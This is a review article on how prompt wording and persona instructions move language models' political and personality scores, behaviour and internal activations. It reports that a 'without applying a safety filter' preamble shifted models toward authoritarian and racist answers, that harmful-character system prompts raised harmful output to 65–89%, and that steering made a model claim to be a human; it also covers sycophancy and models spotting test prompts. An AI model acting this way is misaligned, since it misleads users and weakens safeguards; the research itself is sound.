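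Bućan and colleagues extend this explanation to the authoritarian personas, but it fits those results less well. On the government axis, the models started at about 56, close to the middle. The hardline authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, and the radical libertarian persona moved them to about 85. The models moved 89% of the distance to the authoritarian end but only 67% of the distance to the libertarian end. Either models follow authoritarian instructions more fully, or the authoritarian persona was worded more extremely.

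### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Sakhawat and colleagues gave three political tests to 26 models, but they used only seven to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The ten prompts differed only in one phrase, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" or the same phrase with "view" instead of "opinion". Everything else stayed the same, including a statement that this was an academic survey and an instruction to reply with only an answer code. Each model took each test once with each phrase.

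On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the model accounted for 97% or 99% of the variation, depending on the table in the paper, and the prompt accounted for 1% or less. Across the three tests, the model's share was at least 90% on eight of the nine axes and 73% on the other, an authority scale.

Grok 4.1 Fast was an outlier, scoring +3.0 on the economic axis while the other six models scored between −2.5 and −6.3. The published averages and spreads imply that the choice of model would still account for about 97% of the variation if Grok were excluded.

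The ten phrases were a weak test of the prompt's effect. A model's economic score varied across them with an average standard deviation of 0.24 points. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave each of 26 models the same prompt ten times, the average standard deviation was 0.42. The two sets of models differ, but changing the phrase evidently added little to the usual randomness.

The presence of such a phrase may have mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were tested in both experiments, and the 26-model experiment used no such phrase. Gemini averaged −5.3 on the economic axis without a phrase and −6.3 with one. Llama shifted by 0.7 points on the social axis. Both shifts are at least four times their standard errors. The phrase may not be the cause, since the models' hosts could have changed something between the two experiments.

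The two teams' results are consistent when expressed as percentages of the width of each axis. Replacing the phrase with a synonym typically moved a score by about 1%. The models other than Grok had a standard deviation of 1.3 points around their average, or 7%. The political personas moved models by about 30 points on 100-point axes, or 30%. Differences between models are therefore much larger than the effect of a synonym but much smaller than the effect of an assigned ideology.

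### Three hundred prompt configurations

Most real prompts differ by more than a synonym and don't assign an ideology. Debevc and colleagues tested this kind of variation by changing the language, introductory text, instruction wording, answer labels and order of the options. With personas included, their design has 134,400 possible combinations. They drew 300 for each condition with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws so that, for example, each of the 14 languages appears about equally often. All the varied text was in the user message, so the results apply only indirectly to system prompts.

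Their analysis splits the variance of a model's coordinate $C$ across prompt configurations $s$ into three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[C] \approx \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[\operatorname{Var}[C \mid s]]}_{\text{response entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}_{\text{factor-induced}} + \underbrace{\sigma_{\text{res}}^2}_{\text{residual}}$$

Response entropy, which is a variance despite its name, measures how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The factor-induced part is the variation associated with a named factor $k$, such as language. The residual covers the other effects of changing the prompt, including those of particular combinations of factors.

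Suppose a model has an expected score of −3 under one prompt configuration and −1 under another, and its answers within each configuration have variances of 1.0 and 1.4. Response entropy is the average of those two variances, 1.2. The expected scores are each 1 point from their average, so changing the prompt adds a variance of 1.0. The total variance is 2.2, and about 45% of it comes from the prompt.

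Language was one of the strongest factors, often moving a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Instruction wording, answer labels and option order also had noticeable effects, and their relative importance varied by model and axis. Quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, had the smallest effect. Because the personas generally kept their relative positions in every language, Debevc and colleagues interpret the language effect as measurement drift rather than a sign that the models hold different politics in Slovenian and French.

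Personas had far larger effects in this study too. A free-market persona moved the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from −2.7 to +6.9 on the economic axis, a shift at least 12 times the typical effect of language. A Marxist persona moved it to −7.4.

One introductory text had a large effect without naming an ideology. It told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option, this text moved all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end of the social axis, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Average agreement with a statement about the superiority of "our race" rose by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. The instruction is unusual, but a tester who wanted to prevent refusals might well write something similar.

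### Averaging over prompts

Researchers sometimes seek stable scores by always taking the model's most probable answer. This makes repeated runs identical but can make the score more sensitive to wording. If a small change raises the probability of "agree" from 49% to 51%, the average answer over many runs hardly changes, but the most probable answer can flip from "disagree" to "agree". Debevc and colleagues found that as they reduced the randomness of the model's choices, more of the variation came from the prompt, so the total stayed roughly constant. The effect was strong in the Qwen models and slight in the Gemma models.

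They conclude that one pass through the test gives an unreliable estimate and that researchers should average over many prompts. If a model's expected scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, the expected score for one randomly chosen prompt will typically differ from the average by about a point. An average over 300 independently drawn prompts would typically be off by about 0.06 points (1 ÷ √300).

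An average across prompts is precise only for the prompts the researchers sampled. Adding many prompts with a word limit, or dropping half the languages, could change it. It also need not match what any user sees, since a chat product has its own prompt and each user usually writes in one language. The spread across prompts is a better guide to how much a particular user's experience might differ from the average, so a study should report both.

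### False centrism

Averaging can also make a model look moderate when its answers have nothing to do with the questions. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters, scored close to zero on both axes. Debevc and colleagues therefore counted how often each model's most probable answer was a "strongly" option and how often it pointed to the left or toward liberty. Random answers would give 50% on both measures. The table shows the results for the economic statements.

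| Gemma 3 model | "Strongly" answers | Left-pointing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 79% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 61% | 56% |
| 12 billion | 52% | 61% |
| 27 billion | 61% | 71% |
| 27 billion, centrist persona | 21% | 64% |

The smallest model chose a "strongly" option about four times in five, but its answers pointed left exactly as often as right, so its central position came from strong answers cancelling out. The largest model behaved more like a moderate when it had a centrist persona, mostly choosing the milder options, though nearly two thirds of its answers still pointed left.

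Part of the cancelling is deliberate. Debevc and colleagues presented the options and labels in four arrangements so that a habit such as always picking the first option would average out to zero. Otherwise, a model with that habit would land 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis, because the test's social statements are not evenly balanced. Using four arrangements removes this false lean, but readers can mistake the resulting score for moderation.

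Tests with a neutral option are also harder to interpret, because a score near the midpoint could come from a model with mild views or from one that seldom states a view. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose "neutral" for 81.6% of the statements in Bućan and colleagues' test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so for 6.4%. If the statements had equal weight and Qwen's neutral answers were spread evenly over the axes, its score could be at most about 9 points from the midpoint of 50, even if all its other answers were extreme and on the same side. Qwen's many neutral answers may also have raised its dispersion, since a model that is mostly neutral at first has more room to move once it has a persona.

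### Which statements hold across prompts

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay on the same side of the political centre when the wording changes. It used 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Each statement had three versions, which were the original, a paraphrase and a reversal expressing the opposing side's view. The researchers asked each version in ten ways, making 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered every prompt three times, mostly in free text, giving 88,110 answers. A separate model then classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers dropped the roughly one third of answers that it classified with the least confidence.

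For each side $d$, they subtract the share of answers that disagree with that side's statements from the share that agree, which gives $B_d$. The overall score is

$$\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so $B_{\text{left}}$ is 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, $B_{\text{right}}$ is −0.3, and the overall score is −0.4. A model that agreed with 90% of the statements on each side would score zero, so a habit of agreeing doesn't look like a political lean. It could again be mistaken for centrism, though.

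The models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left however the researchers worded the prompt, although GPT-4 was almost neutral when they asked for its opinion. The leaning of base models, which have learned only to predict text, changed much more with the wording. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the researchers asked for its "opinion" and strongly right when they wrote "please respond". No model leaned clearly right overall. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones show a similar pattern.

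Sakhawat and colleagues found that 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant under a fixed prompt. In Bućan and colleagues' study, all seven models started on the progressive side of the society axis, and six started on the economic left. Most of the exceptions on the economic axis are versions of Grok. Grok 4.1 Fast scored well to the right, Grok 4.3 scored slightly right of centre, and Grok 4 scored −0.4, so a small change of wording could put it on either side of centre.

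It is therefore fairly safe to say which side of the centre most instruction-trained models fall on, provided that the score is a few points from zero and the prompt names no political identity. The second condition is needed because all seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested crossed to the authoritarian side of the government axis under the hardline authoritarian persona.

Exact political coordinates are unreliable because changing the language, or possibly one introductory phrase, can move them by half a point to a point. In the Qwen models, reasoning at length before answering moved the economic score 1.9 points to the left and the social score 1.5 points toward liberty, compared with choosing an option directly. These estimates come from only 12 exactly matching prompts per model.

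Shifts of this size can reorder models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the fourth most left-wing of Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 models on the economic axis. Its score from their other experiment would make it second, to the left of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Five other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, were within 0.23 points of each other, so their order means very little. Changing the questionnaire also reorders models. Faulborn and colleagues ranked their models with each survey, and the correlations between the rankings imply that about one pair of models in five changed order on cultural issues and one in seven on economic issues.

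None of these four studies measured how much of the variance comes from ordinary instructions in a system prompt. The repeated Washington Post test allows a rough calculation for two models. GPT-5.5 argued only for the left in 80% of its answers with the newspaper's prompt and 34% without it, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38% and 9.3%. By the same method used for the invented scores above, 54% of the variation comes from the prompt, 43% from the model and 3% from the interaction. These shares could be quite different for another pair of models. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude both with and without the prompt, but comparing GPT-5.5 without the prompt (34%) to Claude with it (38%) would reverse their ranking.

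## Whether changed scores go with changed behaviour

A shift in a questionnaire score matters to users mainly if the model also handles their requests differently. Two studies gave models personas and measured both their questionnaire scores and their behaviour. In each, the scores shifted roughly as the persona implied, but the measured behaviour changed little or in unrelated directions. This mismatch needs an explanation, because other experiments show that a prompt can greatly change what a model writes.

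### A card game and a moral dilemma

*The Personality Illusion* tested 12 instruction-trained models, from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each completed the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

| Task | What the model does | What the score measures |
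|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing how many are good and bad | Number of cards |
| Implicit association | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black or White | How unevenly it divides pleasant and unpleasant words |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question, rates its confidence, then rates the same answer again | Gap between confidence and accuracy, and between the two ratings |
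| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user who prefers the opposite answer | How often it switches |

The baseline system prompt was either empty, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions". The paper reports only pooled scores for the three prompts, so it doesn't show whether "You are a helpful assistant" changed any scores.

Even without personas, questionnaire scores poorly predicted how the models behaved on the tasks. In people, some traits tend to go with certain behaviours, such as extraversion with risk-taking and agreeableness with less stereotyping. Among the models, only about 24% of such associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. When all associations were counted, significant or not, 82% ran in the human direction for Qwen3 235B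 and 68% for GPT-4o, two of the largest models, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. The study included no reasoning models, so the link could be stronger in the models people use now.

The researchers then added persona instructions, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They expected an agreeable persona to raise agreeableness and sycophancy, and a self-disciplined one to raise self-regulation and reduce risk-taking. They tried three wordings of the instruction, each with three sets of adjectives.

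Their analysis runs backwards, from the score to the prompt. It estimates the probability $P$ that a model had the persona, given its score $z$ in standard deviations:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta z + \text{controls}$$

Each increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by $e^{\beta}$. The ranges below cover the three wordings of the instruction.

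| Persona | β for the matching questionnaire score | β for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

A β of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a β of 0.32 by about 1.4. You can therefore nearly always tell from the questionnaire answers whether the model had a persona, but hardly at all from its behaviour on the tasks, though at least one of the three wordings had a statistically significant effect on sycophancy. The coefficients don't measure how many points a score moved. Even a small shift is easy to detect if a model's questionnaire answers barely vary from run to run.

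The card game is a doubtful test of personality in a language model, because the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points and enough information to calculate how. Suppose 31 cards add 30 points each, and one card subtracts 250 points and ends the game. After 22 good cards, ten cards remain. Nine of them would add 270 points in total, which is more than the bad card would subtract, so turning over another card raises the expected score. After 23 good cards, the remaining eight good ones would add only 240, so it is better to stop. A competent model should choose 23 whether it is described in the prompt as disciplined or reckless. People often fail to work this out, so their temperament can affect how many cards they choose.

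The sycophancy task measures only whether the model changes its answer after hearing the user's view. A compassionate persona might lead the model to answer the dilemma differently from the start, and the sycophancy score would not reflect that.

### Everyday questions with prepared answers

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used material closer to ordinary conversation. It took 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or an advice column, each with five plausible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires on values and personality and rated how similar each response was to their own thinking. A response was tagged with a value, such as benevolence, if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's questionnaire scores for that value.

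The researchers calculated how probable each of eight open models was to write each response. A model's score for a value is an average of averages. Suppose $N$ questions have at least one response tagged with that value. If question $q$ has $n_q$ such responses, and the model gives the $i$-th of them probability $p_{q,i}$, then

$$a_q = \frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{i=1}^{n_q}\log p_{q,i}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N}$$

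Suppose one question has two benevolent responses, with log-probabilities of −60 and −80, and another has only one, at −50. The averages for the two questions are −70 and −50, and the benevolence score is the mean of those, −60. Longer responses have lower probabilities, but the main result held when the researchers corrected for length.

Two questionnaires on the same values gave similar rankings within a model, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the longer questionnaire and the everyday responses was only 0.31. For the Big Five, the corresponding correlations were 0.77 and 0.26.

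The persona experiment used system prompts that gave seven of the models a gender, age group, political orientation or level of education. The researchers compared the resulting shift in ten values with how people in that group differ from others in the European Social Survey. The table shows the cosine between the shift and the survey difference, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

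| Persona | Portrait Values Questionnaire (40 items) | Everyday responses |
|---|---|---|
| Male | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | +0.06 | +0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | +0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | +0.89 | +0.05 |
| Right-wing | +0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | +0.86 | +0.65 |
| No university education | +0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Average | +0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, the models' answers shifted in roughly the same directions as real groups of people differ, especially for age and politics. Their everyday responses also shifted, but on average these shifts did not follow the human differences. Relative to the spread between the ten values, the shifts were 0.67 on the questionnaire and 0.37 in the everyday responses, while the real groups differ by 0.20, so the questionnaire answers exaggerated the differences between groups more than threefold.

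The paper describes the everyday shifts as incoherent, but the table suggests that much of the shift came from something the personas shared, perhaps simply the presence of a system prompt that assigned an identity. Men and women necessarily differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so if a model's everyday responses moved the same way under both personas, its two cosines would be about equal in size with opposite signs. The cosines for gender are −0.59 and +0.62, and those for politics and education show the same pattern. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would remove the shared effect and might reveal a smaller human-like difference.

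### Items that reveal the trait

The same researchers propose that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model with a persona can recognise that an item is about tradition or kindness and give the answer that suits the character. By contrast, one of the everyday dilemmas is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. This is somewhat related to agreeableness, but no word in the dilemma points to the trait.

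To check this, the researchers showed models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the everyday responses.

They also rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewrite, the intended trait explained 24% of the variation between items in the Big Five Inventory, down from 49%, and the share fell in all eight models. In the value questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

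Training may strengthen the response to obvious cues. The researchers compared the base version of four models with a version trained to follow instructions. On the original value items, the intended value explained 42% of the variation in the base models and 61% in the trained ones. On the rewritten items, it explained about 45% in both. The social desirability explanation supposes that an assistant has learned to present itself as kind. Such an assistant would produce this pattern if it recognised which items were about kindness.

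The account is plausible, but the evidence for it concerns consistency between items. The persona experiment used the original questionnaires, so it did not test whether personas would have less effect on the rewritten items.

The everyday responses are also a weak measure of values, even in people. When the researchers used people's own ratings of the responses, the tagged values explained 8.4% of the variation between items, compared with 2.3% by chance. The ratings were still related to people's questionnaire scores. After the researchers linked responses to values using four fifths of the participants, the remaining fifth gave higher ratings to responses that better matched their own questionnaire profiles. But a measure this weak in people could easily miss a modest effect of a persona on a model.

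### Personality, role and style in conversation

Prompts have clearer effects when a model writes its own side of a conversation. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents hold ten-turn conversations. One agent's system prompt combined three elements:

- a personality, either unspecified or high in one of the Big Five traits, for example "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying" for neuroticism
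- a role, which was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there
- a style, which was unspecified, "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible"

Each of these 54 combinations had 20 conversations in English and 20 in Japanese, for a total of 1,080 in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how strongly the agent displayed each trait in the conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

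The table shows the share of variation in the English ratings associated with each element, measured by omega squared. Omega squared is like eta squared but corrects for the share expected by chance. Each row compares the personality prompt for that trait with no personality prompt.

| Rated trait | Personality | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
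| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The personality prompt mattered most for openness and neuroticism. For the other three traits, the style instruction had more effect than adjectives describing the trait. Even when the prompt specified no personality, an emotional style in the chat role made the agent seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less emotionally stable. A rational style made it seem more conscientious but less extraverted and less open. Ordinary instructions, such as style rules, can therefore change how an agent's personality comes across in conversation, just as they can shift its questionnaire scores.

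The situation limited the effect of personality prompts. In the salesperson role, agents with different personality prompts seemed much alike, except for the neurotic one. The emotional style also lowered the conscientious agent's rating in casual chat but not in the shop. People's behaviour depends on the setting too, and Nagao and colleagues draw on psychological theories in which a trait appears differently in different roles.

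Style explained more of the variation than personality partly because of the study's design. Style ranged between two opposite extremes, while the personality prompts only raised traits. An assistant that is already agreeable has little room for a higher rating on a five-point scale when a prompt asks it to be kind. Adding a prompt for a disagreeable salesperson would probably have increased the share of variation due to personality.

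No people rated the conversations. When OpenAI's o3-mini also rated the English ones, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. It is also unclear how much behaviour changed, because a judge may rate a salesperson who writes warmly as more agreeable even if he recommends the same microwave at the same price. Nagao and colleagues did not give GPT-5.2 a questionnaire, so their results don't show whether its questionnaire scores would have changed along with its conversation.

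### Requests to write about politics

Political writing is a task that users really set, so it can be used to measure behaviour. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", which gave 2.49 million prompts in total. The researchers ran eight models on 1,000 of the templates and used Llama 3.1 70B to classify the stance of every text.

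With neutral framing, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues, across formats as different as essays and songs. That stance was neutral on 69 of those issues and clearly positive or negative on the other 111. So its default position often stayed the same even when the requested format changed greatly, although up to half of the texts on each of the 180 issues could have taken a different stance.

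The framing of the request strongly affected what GPT-4o mini wrote. It wrote mostly in favour on 167 issues when the request framed them positively and mostly against on 197 when the request framed them negatively, though it often briefly mentioned the other side. The more often it wrote one-sidedly in favour on an issue by default, the less often it wrote one-sidedly against on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). A direct request therefore changes a model's political writing, but the model's default still affects the result.

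Röttger and colleagues put the framing in the user's request and did not compare system prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Sweden's 2026 election and collected 148,302 responses from six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. The models' stances depended on the issue and the writing task, and no model had a clear overall preference for a party. Bruinsma and colleagues list system instructions, training data and safety policies among the possible causes of such patterns. Rerunning the same prompts with a different system prompt would show how much the instructions contribute.

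Even realistic requests can affect the measurement. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared requests built from templates with requests that a language model had written to imitate real ones. Under neutral framings, the templated requests made models appear to lean further in the direction of the inserted text. Language models were also better than people at spotting the templates. When asked which of three prompts a real user was most likely to have typed, people ranked a templated prompt first 24.7% of the time and models did so 15.5% of the time. Chalkidis did not test whether models answer differently when they recognise an artificial prompt. If they do, the problem affects not only questionnaires but also the card game and the moral dilemmas, which are well-known test formats too.

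### Exaggerated scores or narrow tasks

Questionnaires may exaggerate how much a prompt changes a model, or the behavioural tasks may be too narrow to detect real changes. Both explanations are partly right. The card game has a correct answer that no persona should alter, and the everyday responses measure values weakly. But the questionnaires also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, plausibly because models easily recognise the items.

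Prompts can clearly change behaviour too. Removing the Washington Post's system prompt made GPT-5.5's answers much less one-sided, and GPT-5.2's conversations changed with its instructions. In those cases, the prompt gave rules for the text the model was about to write, whereas the personas in the two studies with negative results described a kind of person and left the model to infer what that person would do. Models seem to apply a prompt most strongly where it is obviously relevant, as a prompt about kindness is to a questionnaire item about kindness.

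If so, questionnaires overstate the effects of trait and demographic personas, but they could understate the effects of ordinary instructions such as word limits.

An experiment could separate the two readings by testing the same models on several measures with the same set of system prompts, including one with a direct instruction to change the behaviour in question.

| Test | Result if questionnaires exaggerate | Result if the tasks are too narrow |
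|---|---|---|
| Tell the model directly to defer to users, then run the sycophancy task | The task score rises | The task score hardly moves |
| Give an agreeable persona the original and the rewritten items | The shift is much smaller on the rewritten items | The shift is similar on both |
| Have people rate free conversations without seeing the prompts | The agreeable persona is hard to tell from the baseline | Raters see the agreeable persona as more agreeable |

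The direct instruction is the easiest of these to run and should come first. If telling a model to defer to users doesn't raise its sycophancy score, then finding that an agreeable persona doesn't raise it either is no evidence about personas. The conversations should also include a disagreeable persona, so that raters can compare two opposite characters and any effect of simply having a persona cancels out.

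## What persona instructions change inside the model

A persona can change a questionnaire score because the model matches each item to the description in the prompt. It could also put the model into a different general state that affects whatever it writes next. Scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have examined the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer. Persona instructions change those numbers in a consistent way, even on questions that don't mention the persona's traits.

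### Turning two prompts into a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per word or word piece at each layer. Unlike the model's parameters, its activations change with the text, including the system prompt.

To find the activations that go with a trait, researchers contrast two sets of answers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated version, in which software takes a trait's description and writes some prompts that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which used a similar method, gives an example of an opposing prompt. It tells the model to respond with detachment and treat the person's emotional state as irrelevant. The model answers questions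 under both kinds of prompt, and a rater discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour. The researchers then average the activations in each group and subtract:

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

Suppose a model had only three activations, averaging (2, 6, 1) under warm prompts and (2, 2, 4) under cold ones. The difference, (0, 4, −3), is the direction for warmth. Researchers score a new prompt by multiplying each activation it produces by the matching number in the direction, adding the results and dividing by the direction's length, 5. The warm average scores 4.2 and the cold one −0.8. A new prompt that produces (5, 5, 2) scores 2.8, about 70% of the way from cold to warm.

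Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model is running. Adding (0, 4, −3) to the cold average gives the warm one. Steering is a stronger test than reading a score, because activations can contain information that the model never uses in its answer. If adding the direction makes the answers warmer, the direction has at least some influence on them.

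Anthropic's researchers tested this on two small models whose parameters anyone can download. The models flattered users when the researchers added the direction for sycophancy. The researchers also wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The trait's direction was more active under prompts that led to answers showing the trait. It became active before the answer began, so the answer's words can't explain the activity. But the researchers' prompts resembled the ones they had used to find the direction, so the measurement may partly detect the instruction itself.

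### Political ideology as a direction

A direction can also come from many examples instead of two opposites. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models of about 7 billion parameters to write statements as 552 American politicians. The user message named the politician but not the party. The researchers recorded the activations of individual attention heads, which are small units within each layer. For each head, they fitted a linear formula to predict the politician's position from liberal to conservative, as political scientists estimate it from voting records.

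For politicians left out of the fitting, rankings from the best single attention heads had a correlation of about 0.85 with the politicians' positions, compared with about 0.15 when the positions were randomly shuffled. Most of the 0.85 could come from knowing the party. If the two parties were equal in size and did not overlap, a formula that separated them perfectly but ordered each party's members at random would reach 0.75. The models therefore seem to encode some differences within parties too.

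The same formulas, derived only from politicians, also predicted the slant of news outlets. When the models wrote as one of 400 outlets, predictions from the 32 best heads combined had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with the outlet's slant. The formulas therefore probably captured more than memorised voting scores.

Kim and colleagues then steered the models as the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each text, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people. Stronger steering toward the conservative end produced more conservative texts, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering had an effect when applied to the early and middle layers, but almost none when applied from the middle layers to the last.

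Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left-right direction can confound distinct political concepts, and they look for separate directions instead. For example, one direction would not be enough for the label "left-libertarian", which moved some small models to the economic right in the persona experiments.

### A system prompt made of questionnaire answers

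Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, described personas through questionnaire answers instead of adjectives. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which cover 16 traits including empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The system prompt listed one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model had to answer the other six as that student. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, half of them base models.

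The larger models mostly reproduced which traits go together in the students, but often linked them too strongly. If one pair of traits had a correlation 0.10 higher than another pair's among the students, the difference was about 0.15 in the answers of the instruction-trained Qwen 14B. Noise in the students' answers may explain some of this exaggeration, because it weakens the correlations between their traits. After Hsu and colleagues corrected for noise, models with at least 7 billion parameters still exaggerated the links between whole questionnaires. The corrected figures showed no exaggeration when all 16 traits were treated separately, but the researchers trust this result less because some of the traits were measured with only two items.

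The researchers wrote system prompts containing answers to all 114 questionnaire items. A "high" prompt set every item for one trait to the top of its scale, a "low" prompt set those items to the bottom, and the other answers were random. The model then answered 20 open questions, such as how it spends a weekend or makes an important decision. For each trait, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over 200 answers to each kind of prompt, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction for that trait. The open questions were not on the questionnaire, so the model could not produce this difference by matching a question to its answer in the prompt.

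These prompts may be flawed. Nine of the 20 loneliness items are reverse-scored, so literally setting every item to the top would describe someone who is both lonely and not lonely. The contrast would then partly measure a tendency to agree with every item, which also distorts ordinary questionnaire scores.

Hsu and colleagues next compared the directions with one another. If lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life, the directions for loneliness and life satisfaction should point away from each other. The first column shows how well the arrangement of all 16 directions matched the students' correlations, with 1 as a perfect match. The second shows how strongly the models' answers linked the traits before the correction for noise, where 1 means as strongly as the students' answers did.

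| Model | Match between directions and students | Strength of links in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, instruction-trained | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 0.37 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.00 |

Similar wording among the items explained almost none of the match. But the base models linked traits in their answers without a human-like arrangement of directions, so a model evidently doesn't need that arrangement to link them.

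Hsu and colleagues recorded only the middle and later layers, and they found the trait information there. In the instruction-trained Qwen 14B, the match was 0.51 about 60% of the way through the network and 0.66 at 75%, the deepest layer they measured. It may be higher in deeper layers.

Their steering results are weaker. In Llama 8B, they pushed the activations toward one trait at a time and recorded how the answers about all 16 traits changed. With directions fitted to real students' scores, the pattern of changes modestly matched the correlations between the students' traits (r = 0.28). With nine of the contrast directions, the match was 0.14, which could be chance. The researchers call the steering exploratory and do not claim that the model used these directions when it answered as a student.

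### How far a role moves a model from the assistant

Persona instructions compete with a character the model already has from training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far different roles are from that character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions for every prompt. They discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the main ways the averages differed.

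In all three models, the roles differed most along a dimension with evaluator and consultant toward one end and bard, ghost and trickster toward the other. The ordinary assistant was only 3% of the range from the evaluator end, but much nearer the middle on the next nine dimensions. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the roles that the models fully played. Models told to play a debugger or a lawyer, which are close to the assistant on this axis, often still introduced themselves as AI. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant in the debugger role, it claimed to be "Alex Carter", a person with more than a decade of experience.

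System prompts that assigned characters likely to help with harmful requests also raised the share of harmful answers to between 65% and 89%, from at most 4.5% when the models received only the question. Lu and colleagues then kept those prompts but limited how far the activations could move from the assistant. This removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of ability.

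The intervention is better evidence than a correlation would be that a persona instruction works through a general internal state. But it might suppress harmful answers whatever their cause, because the assistant end of the axis also encodes harmlessness. Distance along the axis also doesn't identify the character, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

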